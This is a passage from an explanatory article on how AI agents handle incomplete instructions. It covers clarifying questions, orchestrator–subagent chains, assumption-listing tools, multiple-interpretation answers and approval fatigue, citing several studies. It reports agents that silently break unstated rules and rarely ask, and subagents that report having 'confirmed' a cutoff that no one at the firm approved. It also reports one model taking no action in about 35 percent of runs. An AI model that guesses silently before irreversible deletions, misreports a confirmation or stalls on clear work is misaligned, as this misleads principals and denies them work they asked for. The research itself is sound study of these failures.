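| Context, ambiguous | 30.4 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context, missing | 21.0 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint, ambiguous | 72.3 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraint, missing | 77.5 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Answers would help most when the goal is missing, since an agent that doesn't know what to produce often stops and asks. When a constraint was missing, the agents finished as many tasks as they did with complete instructions, but broke the unstated rule in every task they finished. This is little evidence about their skill, because nobody had told them the rule and the tasks included tools that broke it. However, they also seldom asked. If the agents that asked would have succeeded at the usual rate of 76.5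 percent, a 3.2-point gain from asking means that they asked in only about 4 percent of these runs.

The database job looks like this last row. The subagent knows its goal and has its data, so it can finish the work without needing the 24 months. Huang and colleagues advise users to first state what the agent may do and which data it may access, because agents rarely ask about either.

The harness also affected how often agents asked. Averaged over the six incomplete versions, agents asked in 26.6 percent of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5 to 10.7 percent in the other three. Ji and colleagues consider the tendency to ask mainly a property of the model, whereas Huang and colleagues find more variation between harnesses than between models. Neither study tested enough models and harnesses to settle this, and much of the variation in Huang and colleagues' study comes from NullClaw alone.

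### What agents fail to ask

An agent that asks questions may still ask too few. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from real software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent received an incomplete request, questioned a simulated client who knew the full requirements, and then wrote the software without further contact. It was told to clarify the important details and could ask any number of questions.

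Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, stopped asking when the client had fully disclosed an average of only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements. Some of this shortfall is due to the client, which answered only what each question covered. A human client asked about warning emails might mention the 24-month rule unprompted. Agents also didn't necessarily guess wrong about the remaining requirements, because they could infer some of them from the files they had.

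The questions the models did ask helped considerably. With no client to question, GPT-5.6 Luna passed all the tests on 6 percent of the tasks. It passed on 49 percent after questioning the client, and on 75 percent when given the complete requirements from the start. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the corresponding figures were 5, 39 and 71 percent. Once the client had fully disclosed a requirement, the nine models misunderstood it only 3 to 6 percent of the time, so the larger problem was that they didn't ask.

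### When the question goes to another copy

A subagent usually has to ask the orchestrator, which may not know more than it does. A question can recover the 24-month figure if the firm mentioned it in conversation and the orchestrator left it out of the brief. If the firm never mentioned it and the orchestrator runs on the same model, the orchestrator's answer is another draw from the same defaults. With the earlier probabilities, it would reply "24 months" 10 percent of the time, and the expected number of wrong databases would still be 36.

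The exchange could even make the error harder to find. Once the orchestrator has told one subagent to use 12 months, that answer is in its context, and it will probably tell the others the same. The subagents may also report that they confirmed the cutoff, which sounds as though someone at the firm approved it. An orchestrator on a different model might guess a different cutoff, but it wouldn't know the firm's rule either.

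None of these studies tests such a chain. *SWE-Clar* comes closest, because its simulated client also ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and Luna's own results improved greatly after it questioned the client. But the client had the full requirements, so the experiment shows that a copy can pass on information it has. It doesn't show what happens when the copy being questioned lacks that information.

A copy of the model can misstate requirements even when it can read them. Another instance of Luna reviewed each of the client's draft replies and sent back 561 of 4,418. Li and colleagues found that about 54 percent of the returned drafts were wrong, so the client misstated the requirements in about 7 percent of exchanges, or more if the reviewer missed some errors. An orchestrator that relays the firm's answers would do better to copy the firm's words than to paraphrase them.

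A large group of subagents might seem to have one advantage, which is that only one of them needs to ask. If each independently asks 4 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of forty does so is

1 − 0.96⁴⁰ = 0.80.

But copies may share the habit of not asking, just as they share a cutoff. The 4 percent average could mean that all copies ask about the same 4 percent of briefs and none ask about the rest. Forty subagents would then be no more likely to ask than one. Huang and colleagues report only averages, so the chance that at least one of forty asks could be anywhere from 4 to 80 percent.

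The subagent's question also has to reach the firm. An orchestrator could follow a rule of answering only when it can point to where the principal settled the matter. Otherwise, it would pass the question up and hold back the other 39 subagents until the reply comes. To test the rule, researchers could give the same briefs to three kinds of orchestrator, one that knows the answer, one that doesn't, and one that can ask the principal. The second would show how much harm confident but unfounded answers cause.

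### Stating the assumption instead

An agent that states its assumption doesn't have to wait for a reply, but stating it doesn't improve the guess. In the study by Wen and colleagues, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it didn't notice that anything was missing, in three of the four kinds of incomplete question. They suggest that agents tend to notice the worst gaps, and that the gaps they miss are often mild enough for them to guess correctly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. Stating an assumption would be useful because a user could read it and correct the agent, but no user did so in the study, and the scoring gave no credit for openness.

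Wu's AssumptionMiner is meant to make that correction possible. A model reads the prompt and the code, lists every decision the prompt didn't require, and gives a realistic alternative to each. A developer can then confirm or change each entry. Because the tool works from finished code, it can list a choice that every copy would have made. For example, it can flag a 12 that is in the code but not in the request, even without any information about the 24 months.

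Wu tested the tool on 180 programming tasks with 676 known assumptions, two to five per task. The scores are F1, which combines the share of known assumptions that the tool found with the share of its entries that were right. A perfect list scores 1. A combination of two open models scored 0.82 when an entry only had to be of the right type, such as error handling or data format. An entry saying that a function returns an empty list on failure could then match a known assumption that it raises an error, since both concern error handling. The score fell to 0.66 when the entry also had to describe the same decision.

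The stricter figure matters more to a principal, who can't correct the cutoff if the entry mentions an assumption about dates without specifying it. Both figures also depend on the reference list, which GPT-4o wrote. Two developers checked its assumptions for only 30 of the tasks, although they accepted 110 of the 111 they saw. The stricter test uses an automatic measure of similarity, which agreed with human judgement on 24 of 30 sample pairs. The tested models are also old, and newer ones may produce better lists.

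When a developer changes an entry, the tool rewrites only the code that depends on it. Wu reports that this changes less code than alternatives such as regenerating the whole program, but handles knock-on changes poorly, such as when a function starts returning a different kind of result and the code that uses the result has to change too. Finding the right lines is also difficult. On the checked tasks, the standard version of the tool located them accurately enough for 57 percent of assumptions, and a version that used a language model for this step did so for 64 percent.

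With a cutoff, the harder part may be getting the entry to the firm, because the orchestrator can omit the 12-month line from its summary.

### Returning several readings

A list of assumptions shows the principal one result and the choices behind it. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, instead have a model return several interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. In one example, the request to a film database is for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The model writes one query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers, and labels each with its interpretation.

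The researchers trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts the model towards higher scores. For ambiguous requests, the score was the share of valid answers the model covered. For clear ones, it was the share of the model's answers that were right, so needless alternatives lowered it. The trained model found every valid answer for 74 percent of ambiguous database requests. A much larger version of Qwen3, which was only told to look for several readings, did so for 18 percent. On a second set of database requests, which the smaller model had not been trained on, it found every valid answer for 49 percent.

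Saparina and Lapata find that drawing many separate answers from a model doesn't recover the range of readings, much as Richter and Papadakis found with repeated programs. Saparina and Lapata instead have the model write each reading after seeing the previous ones, which encourages it to produce a different one.

The method can produce unnecessary readings of clear questions. In a test on conversations about a text, the trained model's answers to a clear question nearly always included the right one, but only 41 percent of all its answers to such questions were right. It therefore seems to have listed about two readings where one was enough. Saparina and Lapata argue that when safety is at stake, giving too many readings is better than silently choosing one.

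They also limit the list to five readings, which suits a sentence with two possible structures better than a cutoff that could be any number of months. And an agent can't delete the same accounts under three different rules and let the firm choose afterward, the way a reader can choose between two queries. But a subagent could hold off on deleting and count the accounts that each of several cutoffs would remove, so the firm could see how many accounts depend on the choice between 12 and 24 months. Ji and colleagues count a trial run without a question as a silent failure, but a trial run that names its cutoff would show the firm that it still has a decision to make.

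### The cost of interruptions

Questions take up the principal's time, and they may stop being effective if there are too many. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission requests, which Anthropic connects with approval fatigue. Some of those approvals must be sensible, since most of the actions are presumably fine. But a person who has already approved many requests may not notice that the next delete command uses 12 months as the cutoff for inactive accounts. A direct question, such as "How many months without activity make an account inactive?", is harder to answer without thinking.

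Agents that frequently ask questions also delay work that they could have done. Even when the instruction named its target exactly, Haiku took no action in about 35 percent of runs, although some of those instructions were vague in other ways. Interrupting is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the damage it would cause, exceeds the harm from the delay. Stating an assumption may be enough for work that the agents can redo, but even a slow reply would be worth waiting for before a permanent deletion based on a doubtful default.

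Li and colleagues found that two models did much worse when they could ask questions while coding as well as beforehand. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 26 percent of the tasks, compared with 49 percent when it asked only beforehand, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 13 percent, compared with 39. Li and colleagues suspect that the agents confused earlier assumptions with newer answers. The result favours collecting questions before the work begins, though these were two of the weaker models in the study and stronger ones might cope better.

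An orchestrator could do this by asking each of the forty subagents for its assumptions and starting the deletions only after the firm has replied. At Wu's average of 3.8 assumptions per task, it would receive about 150 entries. The two developers who checked Wu's list each spent about four hours on 111 entries, or roughly two minutes per entry, so reading all 150 at that pace would take more than five hours. Shared defaults would help here. If the copies made mostly the same choices, the orchestrator could merge the entries into a list of four or five, which someone at the firm could read in about ten minutes, and each correction would apply to all forty databases. This is an inference from separate results, and no experiment has tested it with a real team of subagents. The merged list should also keep the rare choices. From an entry such as "12 months in 34 databases, 24 in 4 and 6 in 2",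 the firm could see at once that nobody had given the agents a number.
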